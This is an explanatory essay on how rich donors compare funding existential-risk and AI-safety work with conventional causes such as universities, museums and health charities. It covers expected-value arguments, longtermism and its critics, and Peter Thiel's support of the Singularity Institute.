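# How donors weigh existential risk and transformative AI against conventional charitable causes

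## Where large gifts usually go, and how giving to the far future differs

Even very rich donors must choose among causes, because they cannot pay for everything they think worthwhile. Most large gifts go to conventional causes: universities, hospitals, museums, religion and aid to the poor. Since the mid-2000s, a small group of donors, most of whom made their money in technology, have also funded work on more distant dangers. Above all, they have funded AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ones not yet built, from causing serious harm.

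Donors who pay for such research tend to explain it with a few ideas, including the *Singularity*, the hypothesised point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future change too fast to extrapolate. The term doesn't imply that the outcome will be good or bad. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, took its name from the idea. Its members thought smarter-than-human machines nearly inevitable within a century, according to China Daily's *Facebook, PayPal tycoon embraces sci-fi future* (2010).

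An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. Possible sources include AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A disaster that killed millions would not count if civilisation recovered.

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is based on the AI's effects, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind, and donors don't have to believe in a Singularity to plan for transformative AI.

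### The scale of conventional giving

Americans gave an estimated $617.20 billion to charity in 2025, 3.0% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Researchers at Indiana University prepare the estimate each year, mostly from tax data and economic indicators.

| Recipients | 2025, $ billion | Share | Change after inflation |
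|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 151.58 | 23% | −0.2% |
| Human services | 99.50 | 15% | +2.6% |
| Education | 92.01 | 14% | +8.9% |
| Gifts to foundations | 79.05 | 12% | −18.3% |
| Public-society benefit | 72.06 | 11% | +8.7% |
| Health | 61.43 | 9% | +3.3% |
| International affairs | 33.02 | 5% | +1.4% |
| Arts, culture and humanities | 27.31 | 4% | +4.7% |
| Environment and animals | 24.57 | 4% | +8.2% |

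The shares are percentages of the total given to all recipients, which also includes about $26 billion to individuals, mostly in donated medicines. That total is larger than $617.20 billion, partly because a donor may deduct a gift in one year and the charity may record it in another. Education, health and the arts together received about 27%.

The table has no row for existential risk. The public-society benefit category includes independent research institutions and advocacy groups, so a gift to an AI-safety institute would probably count there, or under education if the institute belonged to a university.

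These totals combine gifts from the rich and from everyone else, and the two groups give differently. Jon Bergdoll, the lead analyst for Giving USA, wrote in The Conversation's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) that giving grew fastest for education and public-society benefit, which wealthier donors favour. Giving to religion, which depends more on people of ordinary means, has grown by only 1.2% in real terms since 2005.

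The largest single gifts show the preference more clearly. The *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, a trade newspaper, ranks each year's biggest publicly announced donations, and those for 2025 totalled $5 billion, according to Di Mento (2025) in *Phil and Penny Knight’s donation to OHSU*. Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike, and his wife Penny gave $2 billion of this for cancer care and research at Oregon Health & Science University. Warren Buffett gave $746.7 million in stock to a family foundation, and Jeff Bezos's mother and stepfather pledged $500 million to UNICEF USA for child nutrition. Further down the list were $600 million in two gifts for university athletics, $300 million for a hospital and health-care training in South Dakota, and about $200 million to enlarge an art museum.

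A second *Chronicle* list ranks donors by everything they gave in the year. The top 50 gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025. Three scholars of philanthropy, Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, called education and medicine a perennial favourite of such donors in *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (2026). The donors also change little; 16 of the top 20 had appeared at least once in the previous five years.

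In September 2026 the hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin gave Carnegie Mellon $3 billion, the largest gift ever made to an American university. Two-thirds of it will build a campus in Miami, and *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that the university will rename its computer science program after him. Griffin's reasons were civic. He told Bloomberg that great American cities have great universities, and he wanted the same prosperity around the Miami campus (*Ken Griffin commits $3bn to Carnegie Mellon in single largest donation ever*). The university's president cited AI as a reason to rethink teaching and research. A donor can therefore respond to AI on a very large scale and still follow the conventional pattern of giving.

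### Why the wealthy favour universities and museums

For *Why the Wealthy Give* (1995), the sociologist Francie Ostrower interviewed nearly one hundred rich donors in and around New York City. She found that they had made philanthropy a way of life, through which their class conducted its social and cultural life, and she attributed the popularity of educational and cultural causes to this. A gift to the right museum brings a donor into the company of its other supporters. Causes formed a hierarchy of prestige, and donors who departed from it tended to have some other source of identity, such as religion, ethnicity or gender.

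Interviews in one city, before the internet fortunes existed, cannot show how much money each motive moves, and people may describe their own motives too favorably. But the finding about departures from the hierarchy matters for far-future causes because it suggests that donors who depart from it often care about the opinion of another group. Silicon Valley looked like such a group in 2010, when China Daily reported that its elite had never been much interested in important buildings. Later gifts cast doubt on that description. The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) reported a $371.5 million pledge from David Duffield, founder of the software company PeopleSoft, after which Cornell named its engineering college for him. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori made a $75 million matching gift (one that adds a fixed amount for each dollar others give, up to a limit) for a college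 of art and design that will carry their names.

Economists have approached the same behaviour by asking what a donor gets out of giving. Suppose a person has wealth *w*, spends *x* on private consumption and gives *g* to a cause, while everyone else gives *R*. The cause receives *G* = *g* + *R*. A pure altruist cares only about *x* and *G*, and since *x* + *g* = *w*, the choice comes down to dividing a fixed sum:

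*x* + *G* = *w* + *R*

If the government taxes this person one dollar and spends it on the cause, wealth *w* falls by one and *R* rises by one, so the right-hand side stays the same. The altruist still wants the same *x* and *G*, and so cuts the gift by exactly one dollar. Real donors do not behave this way. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, therefore let the donor's satisfaction depend on *g* itself as well as on *x* and *G*. He called the extra satisfaction a "warm glow". Because a smaller gift reduces that glow, the tax displaces less than a dollar of giving.

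Andreoni's donor cares who gives. MacKenzie Scott, the novelist and former wife of Jeff Bezos, has described something similar. Lake (2026), in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*, quoted her as writing that generosity engages the same pleasure centres in the brain as food and sex. But the theory does not predict which cause will produce the most warm glow, and someone could feel it after paying a mathematician to think about AI. To explain why donors fund a hospital wing instead, one has to add that people feel more about what they can see or have lived through.

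Plenty of anecdotes support that addition. Jon and Mindy Gray, who gave $63.6 million in 2025, mainly support research on the inherited cancers that killed Mindy's sister, and every year they attend a gathering of the students whose scholarships they fund. "You should not be doing this work in areas that don't move you," Mindy Gray said in WTOP News' *Michael Bloomberg, biggest donor of 2025, tops Philanthropy 50 list* (2026). Di Mento recounted that the Knights' $2 billion grew out of knowing one cancer researcher, Brian Druker, for nearly two decades. They began with a $100 million naming gift in 2008. The Philanthropist's *Why do rich people give?* (2025) reports that rich donors surveyed in 2012 and 2022 also said they wanted to connect with the people and organisations they supported. Between the two surveys, the share who thought that wealth brings a responsibility to society rose from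 a quarter to a half.

Donors can also gain prestige from giving. Unlike warm glow, which a person can enjoy in secret, prestige requires an audience that knows of the gift and thinks well of the cause. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, an economics teaching handbook, lists prestige among the motives for giving, along with guilt, sympathy and social pressure. The economist William Harbaugh has built models around it, as have the economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad.

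Naming a building or school after a donor meets both requirements, and universities offer this freely. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Here's a list of the biggest donations to colleges in 2026* (2026), Drexel's engineering college, Washington University's public health school and Indiana University's graduate business school all took or promised to take donors' names in 2026. Even gifts to a cause as abstract as democracy follow this pattern. Lake (2026) reported in *MacKenzie Scott's gifts come with no strings* that the four largest gifts to democracy programs, totaling $189 million, all went to university institutes named after the donors.

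Prestige cannot explain every large gift. Anonymous donors on the same college list gave $225 million to Centre College in Kentucky and $150 million to the University of Richmond. Scott, a larger exception, has given away more than $26 billion since 2019, mostly without conditions and without asking for her name on anything.

Museums and universities can also promise permanence, and they can measure what a gift did. In April 2026 Mitchell Rales's family foundation gave $116 million to the National Gallery of Art in Washington to permanently endow a program that lends the gallery's works to museums around the country. Observer's *The Largest Cash Gifts to U.S. Art Institutions So Far in 2026* (2026) put the program's audience at nearly 900,000 visitors in about a year. Rales had supported the gallery for two decades and had served as its president, so he had friendship, standing and evidence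 of success as reasons to give there.

Tax relief explains less about donors' choice of cause than critics sometimes suggest. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report hostile to concentrated wealth, estimates that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American donates, but a donor can deduct a gift to an AI-safety charity as well as a gift to an opera house.

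### The models and the promises

Donors who want a precedent usually cite Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller. Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, published "The Gospel of Wealth" in 1889, an essay that called it a disgrace for a rich man to die with his fortune. The New Indian Express recounted that he had given away about $350 million by his death, most of what he had, and that a trust he set up still makes grants. Rockefeller's oil money built universities and paid for medical research and public health campaigns around the world. Campbell and colleagues trace donors' present preference for education and health partly to Carnegie's essay, and the connection is sometimes very direct, since the university that received Griffin's $3 billion began in 1900 as the Carnegie Technical Schools. Rockefeller's example is more open-ended. A donor to AI safety could cite it with some justification,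 because medical research was a bet on knowledge that did not yet exist.

The modern version of Carnegie's rule is the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started it in 2010 with 40 signatories, and it had nearly 260 by 2025 (Observer, 2025). Signatories choose which causes to support. Most of the 14 who joined in 2025 named familiar ones such as health and education, although one couple, Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb, also fund work on digital sentience. Critics object that the money moves slowly. The Institute for Policy Studies, which also published *Gilded Giving*, found that the combined wealth of the original American signatories had grown by 283% since 2010, and that much of their giving had gone into private foundations.

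A *private foundation* is a charity with a single source of funds, usually one family or company. American law requires it to spend at least 5% of its assets each year and to publish its tax return. It can keep the rest invested indefinitely, which critics dislike.

A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity on where to send it. Outsiders may learn very little about these gifts. The *Chronicle* leaves Scott off its list of top donors because she will not say how much she puts into such funds.

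A donor can also give through an ordinary company, usually a limited liability company, which has no minimum payout and files no public return. The AI company Anthropic has chosen this form for its charitable fund. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that with this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

### What a gift to reduce existential risk lacks

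By comparison, a gift to prevent a catastrophe offers the donor little. If the work succeeds, the people it saves include everyone alive at the time and perhaps all their descendants, but none of them will know they were in danger, so they can't thank the donor. Nor can the donor hold a gathering for them like the one where the Grays can meet their scholars each year.

Gifts to AI safety usually don't put a donor's name on a building, because the money goes to salaries and computing. This is partly an accident of history. A university could open an AI-safety institute named after a donor, as other universities have done for democracy, and the donor would then get some of the usual rewards. A small independent nonprofit has no campus or famous alumni to add prestige to the donor's name.

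A donor who pays to prevent extinction may never learn whether the gift helped, because humanity would also survive if the danger had never been real. Plenty of conventional research is slow too, and the Knights have no guarantee that their $2 billion will cure anyone, but clinical trials report along the way and a cancer institute treats patients in the meantime. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who backed the Singularity Institute and thought ordinary philanthropy too timid about technology, accepted the long wait, telling an interviewer in 2010 that such things deserved work "even if they take centuries". Scott has also defended giving whose benefits are hard to track, but her money goes largely to causes such as housing and disaster recovery, where recipients can at least report what they did with it.

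Finally, donors to the far future have had no settled body of experts to rely on. The Knights did not need to understand leukaemia, since they could rely on Druker and on the medical profession's opinion of him. Someone considering a gift to the Singularity Institute in 2010 faced a field that, according to China Daily, some people believed in fervently and others considered fantasy. That donor had to judge the argument personally or trust somebody else who claimed to have done so. Many donors later turned for that judgment to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out where a given sum does the most good. Its influence among the rich in general remains modest. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, told The New Indian Express that it had shaped some donors' giving without having "dramatically upset the apple cart".

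## Comparing a museum wing, a health charity and an attempt to prevent catastrophe

Effective altruists think that a donor can compare causes as different as art and eyesight. The best-known attempt is "Good Charity, Bad Charity", an article the philosopher Peter Singer published in the *New York Times* in August 2013. Singer had read on the website of a large firm that advises donors that there is obviously no objective answer to which cause to support, and he disagreed. He explained later that year, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development*, that he had picked two causes so far apart that the comparison would be easy.

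Singer imagined a donor choosing whether to give $100,000 to a local museum for a new wing or to a charity that prevents trachoma, an infectious eye disease that slowly blinds people in poor countries. In his figures, which the blog Afflictor reprinted, the wing would cost $50 million and a million people a year would enjoy it for 50 years, for a total of 50 million visits. The donor would pay one five-hundredth of the cost, and so could take credit for improving 100,000 visits. The charity can spare one person 15 years of impaired sight followed by 15 years of blindness for every $100, so the same gift would protect 1,000 people.

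The donor therefore has to weigh each case of blindness against 100 better visits. Singer imagined a demon who blinds one in every 100 visitors to the new wing for 15 years. He thought people should stay away even if the demon blinded only one in 1,000. Createquity's *Uncomfortable Thoughts* (2013) quotes him concluding that the charity is at least ten times better value, since the real trade is one case per 100 visits.

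Singer's figure of $100 per case may be too low. He told the Council that most published estimates were lower still. But *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, which examined a similar claim from his 2013 TED talk, estimated that one operation costs about $20 to $60 and that averting one case of blindness takes 6 to 20 operations, or between $120 and $1,200 per case. At the top of that range, the donor is weighing one case against 1,200 visits, so the example of the one-in-1,000 demon is no longer enough to decide between them. Singer's conclusion still holds, because he said the odds would have to reach one in millions before he would seriously think about going in.

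He conceded that other comparisons were much harder. If someone preferred to spend the money on climate change, he said, the answer would depend on their chances of making any difference. A gift to prevent human extinction raises the same difficulty in a more extreme form.

### Adding a small chance of preventing extinction

Suppose the donor gets a third request, from a group that hopes to make human extinction slightly less likely. The gift will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a minute chance of saving everybody. Effective altruists usually compare such a gift with a health charity by *expected value*: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the donor counts only people alive today,

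expected lives saved per dollar = (reduction in the probability of extinction × people alive) ÷ cost

This table is based on a gift of $1 million and a world population of 8 billion. The reductions are illustrative, since nobody has measured what such a gift achieves.

| Reduction bought by $1 million (illustrative) | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1,250 |
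| 2.5 in 100 million | 200 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $1.25 million |

The second row gives the break-even point against a health charity that saves a life for $5,000. *Finishing the fight*, Giving What We Can's appeal for malaria programs, uses this round figure. Such a charity saves 200 lives with $1 million, and 200 divided by 8 billion is 2.5 in 100 million. A donor who accepts the method should fund the group if the gift would reduce the risk by more than this, and the charity if the reduction would be smaller.

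GiveWell (2021), a nonprofit that rates charities by the evidence for their work, publishes a cost per life saved for each of its top charities. The current figures, from November 2025, are averages across its grants from 2022 to 2024. Each figure gives a slightly different break-even point.

| Program | Cost per life saved | Break-even reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 3.6 in 100 million |
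| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 3.1 in 100 million |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 2.8 in 100 million |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 2.3 in 100 million |

A cheaper health program gives the extinction group a slightly harder target to match. GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* puts the cost of saving a life with vitamin A at $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the place. Its *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* says GiveWell might be overestimating the program's cost-effectiveness by about 20% because it had ignored the overlap with an antibiotic program. That whole range of costs moves the break-even point only from 12.5 to 1.5 in 100 million, while the illustrative reductions in the first table differ by a factor of 1,000. GiveWell also has 11 large randomised trials of vitamin A to work from, whereas no trial can measure how far $1 million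 reduces the risk of extinction.

A donor can instead try to start with the whole problem and work down. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10%, and $100 billion of well-chosen work would remove a tenth of it. Each million dollars then reduces the risk by an average of one in 10 million, and the gift beats all four health programs. If the same improvement costs $1 trillion, the average falls to one in 100 million and all four programs beat the gift. Both costs are guesses. The donor also needs to know what the next million would add, which may differ from the average, so effective altruists ask about *neglectedness*, or how little money or effort a problem already receives. The first few researchers in a field may each achieve more than the thousandth.

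### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far the calculation has treated extinction as 8 billion deaths. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that this leaves out nearly all of the loss, because humanity might one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and if 10 billion people could live around each one, it could hold 10²³ people. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

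Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could bring their settlement forward by only years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

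*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) makes a similar argument without assuming that people settle space. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, then 10¹⁶ people will live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives. Counting future people, a $1 million gift that achieved this would save lives for a cent each, whereas it was less cost-effective than malaria nets when only living people counted.

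Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for giving that aims to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepted that people also have other moral aims. His reasoning is one of the main sources of *longtermism*, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

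The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Many people doubt the last assumption, since someone who never exists has not lost anything. Bostrom considered one such view, that extinction is bad only for the people whose lives it makes worse. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person alive, which he considered a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. He thought a donor with this view should treat existential risk as very important but not overriding, and would need detailed calculations to choose a cause.

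That donor can use the first formula again, but counting years of life instead of lives. If a child saved from malaria can expect to live 60 more years, this raises the break-even point by half, from 2.5 to 3.75 in 100 million. Bostrom added that people alive today might gain enormously if advanced technology arrived in time to extend their lives. Someone who cares only about them would therefore have a reason to want the technology developed quickly as well as safely.

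### Objections to the calculation

Critics often complain that the probabilities are invented. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, raised this objection against the Singularity Institute. Bostrom replied to a version of this objection in 2012. He wrote that a risk that is hard to quantify may still be large, and that a person who can't tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion should treat the cave as dangerous. He also pointed out that when an analysis puts the chance of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake may be much higher.

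This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the danger. But the formula depends on how much one gift changes the danger, and the cave example doesn't help estimate that. A gift might even increase it, for instance if safety researchers discover something that lets others build dangerous systems sooner.

A better reply is that donors to ordinary causes guess at probabilities too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, quoted a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, about the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. Matthews calculated that Coefficient Giving's standards would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the law repealed ten years early. Nobody can verify that 1% either, but forecasters can draw on a century of attempts to repeal the Jones Act. They have no comparable history for estimating a one-in-10-million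 effect on human survival.

Others accept that the probabilities are meaningful but object to using them to maximise expected value. In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with an unimaginably large reward. You think he is lying, but you can't be certain, and he can always promise more. If you maximise expected value, some promise will be large enough to make you hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this willingness *fanaticism*. Bostrom's numbers raise the same worry, because with 10⁵² future lives at stake, almost any nonzero probability of saving them would outweigh every hospital in the world. The political scientist Daniel Drezner complains that longtermists take a reasonable assumption, that people should think about future generations, to absurd extremes. He also thinks that their critics need better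 ideas about existential risk.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Most people would trade a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a thousand times larger. They could then be offered a slightly smaller chance of a benefit a thousand times larger again, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the one before, yet after enough of them the person is left with a negligible chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to refuse some trade along the way, and so has to accept that a tiny drop in probability can outweigh any increase in the benefit, however large.

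Donors can also reject the rule that they should maximise expected value. Most people see nothing wrong with preferring 30 extra years of healthy life for certain to an even chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 years on average. But a risk-averse donor who gives enough extra weight to the worst case could conclude that extinction is safer than survival, because humanity's future might be very long and miserable instead of very long and happy. Few people would accept that, so the example seems to me as damaging to strong risk aversion as to expected value.

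In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney examined whether anyone can predictably affect the far future. Suppose that each year there is a probability *r* that some later event wipes out the difference a gift has made. The effect then lasts 1/*r* years on average, which is a century if *r* is 1% and a million years if *r* is one in a million. Tarsney built more detailed models on this idea, and the case for longtermism held up well for people willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds. On some plausible assumptions, though, most of the value came from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For people who don't want such long odds of huge payoffs to decide their choices, the case may depend on disputed facts about how long our influence can last.

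David Thorstad raised a different problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). People who think extinction is likely tend to think that preventing it is especially valuable, but he argued that a high risk can make prevention less valuable. Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. A gift that lowers the risk in this century alone by *d* makes it more likely that humanity will enjoy this century and whatever follows, so it adds

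*d* × [*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …] = *dv*/*r*

A larger *r* makes the answer smaller, because humanity would probably not last long after escaping the present danger. Even a gift that eliminated all of this century's risk, making *d* equal to *r*, would add only *v*, the value of one century.

Suppose 10 billion people live in each century and the gift reduces the risk by one in 10 million. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the gift saves a million expected lives. If it is 20%, the top of the range that Bostrom called fairly typical of estimates for this century, the gift saves 5,000. Longtermists usually reply that the risk will fall and stay low once humanity has learned to handle its most powerful technologies. The expected number of lives saved would then be large again, but longtermists would have to explain why the risk should fall so far and for so long.

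A donor who accepts Thorstad's argument can no longer rely on Bostrom's astronomical estimates, but preventing catastrophe may still be a better use of money than malaria nets. A $1 million gift would cost only $200 per life if it saved 5,000 lives in expectation. But if it reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, it would save only five, at $200,000 each. The donor therefore still has to estimate how much the gift would reduce the risk, which no one can do well.

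### The defence of giving to culture

Singer's article angered many people in the arts. Createquity reported that they called his argument "absurd" and "tyrannical", and that Bill Gates caused fresh alarm by supporting it. Singer was criticising donors more than museums. He later wrote in *The logic of effective altruism* that the money two New York museums were spending on extensions would have done more good if spent on saving poor people's sight, but he didn't think the museums should divert it, because they had a different purpose and past donors might sue.

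Several replies disputed Singer's facts. Laura Zucker, director of the Los Angeles County Arts Commission, asked in a letter on the Americans for the Arts website what would happen to his calculation if the trachoma charity failed to reach the people who needed it most, while the museum hired local workers who could then afford health insurance. A more careful calculation could include both possibilities. *Good Charity, Bad Charity* (2013), a blog post that borrowed Singer's title, warned that museums and orchestras would collapse if every donor took his advice. They probably would, but Singer was advising one donor about the next $100,000. If many donors followed his advice, the cases of blindness that are cheapest to prevent would run out, and the remaining museums would become more valuable, long before the last museum closed.

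Universities have a stronger practical defence. Financial Advisor's *Harvard University Deserves Ballmer’s Millions* objected that Singer takes a cure for trachoma as given and asks only how to distribute it. A civilisation that discovers cures can't be so single-minded, because nobody knows in advance which studies will matter. But that argument doesn't show that a rich university needs the next dollar. Singer, who taught at Princeton, doubted that his money would make much difference there, unless perhaps it brought in poor students from developing countries.

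The deepest disagreement is over whether all good things can be measured on one scale. Pluralists think they can't. *International Aid*, a philosophical critique of Singer, calls his ideal "monomaniacal" because many values can make a life morally good. On this view, a good person must be beneficent but may show it without fighting poverty or any other great evil.

Pluralists can defend this with a simple test. Suppose a donor can't decide between the museum wing and the trachoma charity. If the two were equal in value, a slight improvement to either would settle the choice. But telling the donor that the wing will have somewhat better lighting probably won't settle it. Neither option seems better, and they don't seem equal either. Philosophers call such goods *incommensurable*. If pluralists are right, someone who loves painting and gives to the museum hasn't miscalculated, because there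 is no correct ranking of the two gifts.

A pluralist can also use Singer's demon thought experiment against him. Few people would risk blindness to see a new wing, but few would risk it for a concert, a lecture or a walk in the park either. If they refused all of these, they would lose much of what they want their sight for. The test shows that one person's sight is worth more than one person's afternoon out, which was not in dispute, but a society also has to decide what kind of life to offer people who can already see.

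Singer picked an easy case to show that at least some comparisons are possible, and I think he was right about that. A pluralist can agree that paying for a gold doorknob in the museum instead of saving 1,000 people's sight would be a bad choice. But pluralists have to draw the line somewhere between the doorknob and a great collection, without a formula.

Bostrom wrote that his argument for reducing existential risk would still work if a good life included relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as a significant part of that value adds up across people. Pluralists doubt that this value adds up in a way that can rank every cause. But extinction would destroy the museums and everyone who might visit them, so pluralists have reason to give something to prevent it. Some funders divide their money among several moral outlooks for similar reasons, a practice called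 worldview diversification.

### How people judge extinction and charity

Psychologists have tested how ordinary people respond to some of these arguments. One starting point is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

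Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar comparison to 2,507 people from the British and American public and British student populations, with a smaller catastrophe that killed 80% of people. As Parfit had guessed, most participants did not think the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one. Fewer than a quarter did in the basic version. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when survival would lead to a utopian future. People seem to think first of the deaths, and to give the lost future more weight when someone draws their attention to it.

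*How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but participants thought the chance would need to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority, and arguments did little to change their minds. On Bostrom's view, a chance far below 1% would be enough.

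Personal taste also affects which charities people choose, even when they have good information. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018), Berman, Barasch and colleagues gave people effectiveness figures that were easy to compare. Participants often chose a less effective charity because they preferred its cause. They relied on such figures much more when choosing a financial investment or distributing aid on behalf of an organisation. This may matter for very rich donors, who can hire staff to make grants, although the participants were not deciding what to do with a fortune.

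Some donors may not know how much charities differ in effectiveness. Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that people typically guessed that the best charities helping the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts put the difference at about 100 times. Giving Multiplier, which cites this research in *We match donations to the charities of your choice*, lets donors split a gift between their favourite charity and one that experts recommend, and adds money to both.

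## Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel was the Singularity Institute's best-known early backer. He gave it roughly $1.6 million in total, much of it between the winter of 2005–06 and early 2014, and recommended it to other rich people in technology. His foundation stopped giving to it long ago, and he now considers its co-founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most dangerous to technological progress.

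The institute's aims have changed at least as much as Thiel's. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its early mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant the machine would stay beneficial to humans. When Thiel arrived, the institute was asking for money to build advanced AI safely and wasn't asking anyone else to stop building it.

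### A rule for giving

Thiel told Reason in September 2007, at the institute's annual Singularity Summit, that he wanted to fund worthwhile causes with no market mechanism to support them (*'Technology Is at the Center'*). Some would benefit all of humanity, but the benefits were diffuse and the costs fell on a few. Some would also take 20, 30 or 40 years, longer than a company can wait for a profit. Governments and universities might have filled the gap, but he thought they avoided ideas that were too unconventional or suited nobody's political agenda. He suspected that such causes were the only part of philanthropy short of money.

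The institute fitted this rule well in 2007. If someone worked out how to keep a very powerful AI safe, everyone would benefit, including people who had paid nothing, and no company could expect to earn much from the discovery.

Thiel's rule resembles the effective altruists' idea of neglectedness, but he did no calculation to support it. When Reason asked whether he was betting on a Singularity, he answered that nobody could put a probability on an event that happens only once. He said people in the early twentieth century couldn't have put one on a communist revolution either, but would still have done well to worry about it. That is a fair defence of taking the subject seriously, but it doesn't help a donor choose. Investors and universities also ignore bad ideas, so a donor still has to judge which neglected ideas are "worthwhile", and Thiel had no test for that.

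Thiel thought people were overlooking AI in particular because he saw "just no imagination at all" about computers running the world. He thought they could easily imagine the climate changing, and might even become hysterical about it, because everyone talks about the weather.

Thiel opposed slowing the development of AI. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". A donor with these views could happily support a group that planned to build friendly AI, but not one that wanted to halt AI.

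### What he paid for

Part of Thiel's money reached the institute through matching gifts. From December 2005 to February 2006, in the first of these drives, he matched others' donations up to $100,000, and the drive reached its target. In May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 challenge to fund a long-term research program. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that Thiel provided half of those matching funds and joined the institute's advisory board.

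By the last match, in December 2013, the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thiel offered a dollar for each dollar that others gave, and three dollars for each dollar from anyone giving $5,000 or more for the first time, up to $250,000 in total. Other donors would have needed to give about $83,000 to use up his money if every gift had earned the triple match, and $250,000 if none had. MIRI warned that it didn't expect to reach the limit without many new large donors, but it did so three weeks early.

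A match may persuade other people to give, and it lets the main donor see whether anyone else believes in the cause. American tax law provides another reason for matching. To count as a public charity, a nonprofit normally must show that it gets at least a third of its support from the public over several years, although in some cases a tenth is enough. A private donor's gifts count towards that share only up to 2% of the total. Suppose a charity raises $1 million, including $900,000 from one donor. Only $20,000 of that gift counts, so with $100,000 from small donors the public share is 12%. If the main donor gives $500,000 and small donors match it, the share is 52%.

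The Thiel Foundation's gifts to the institute total $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. The three matches account for at most $550,000 of this, so about two-thirds came in other ways. The total was large for the institute but small for Thiel. Parloff (2014) reported in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* that the foundation was then giving away $13 million to $15 million a year. At that rate, its eight years of support for AI safety equaled roughly six weeks of its giving.

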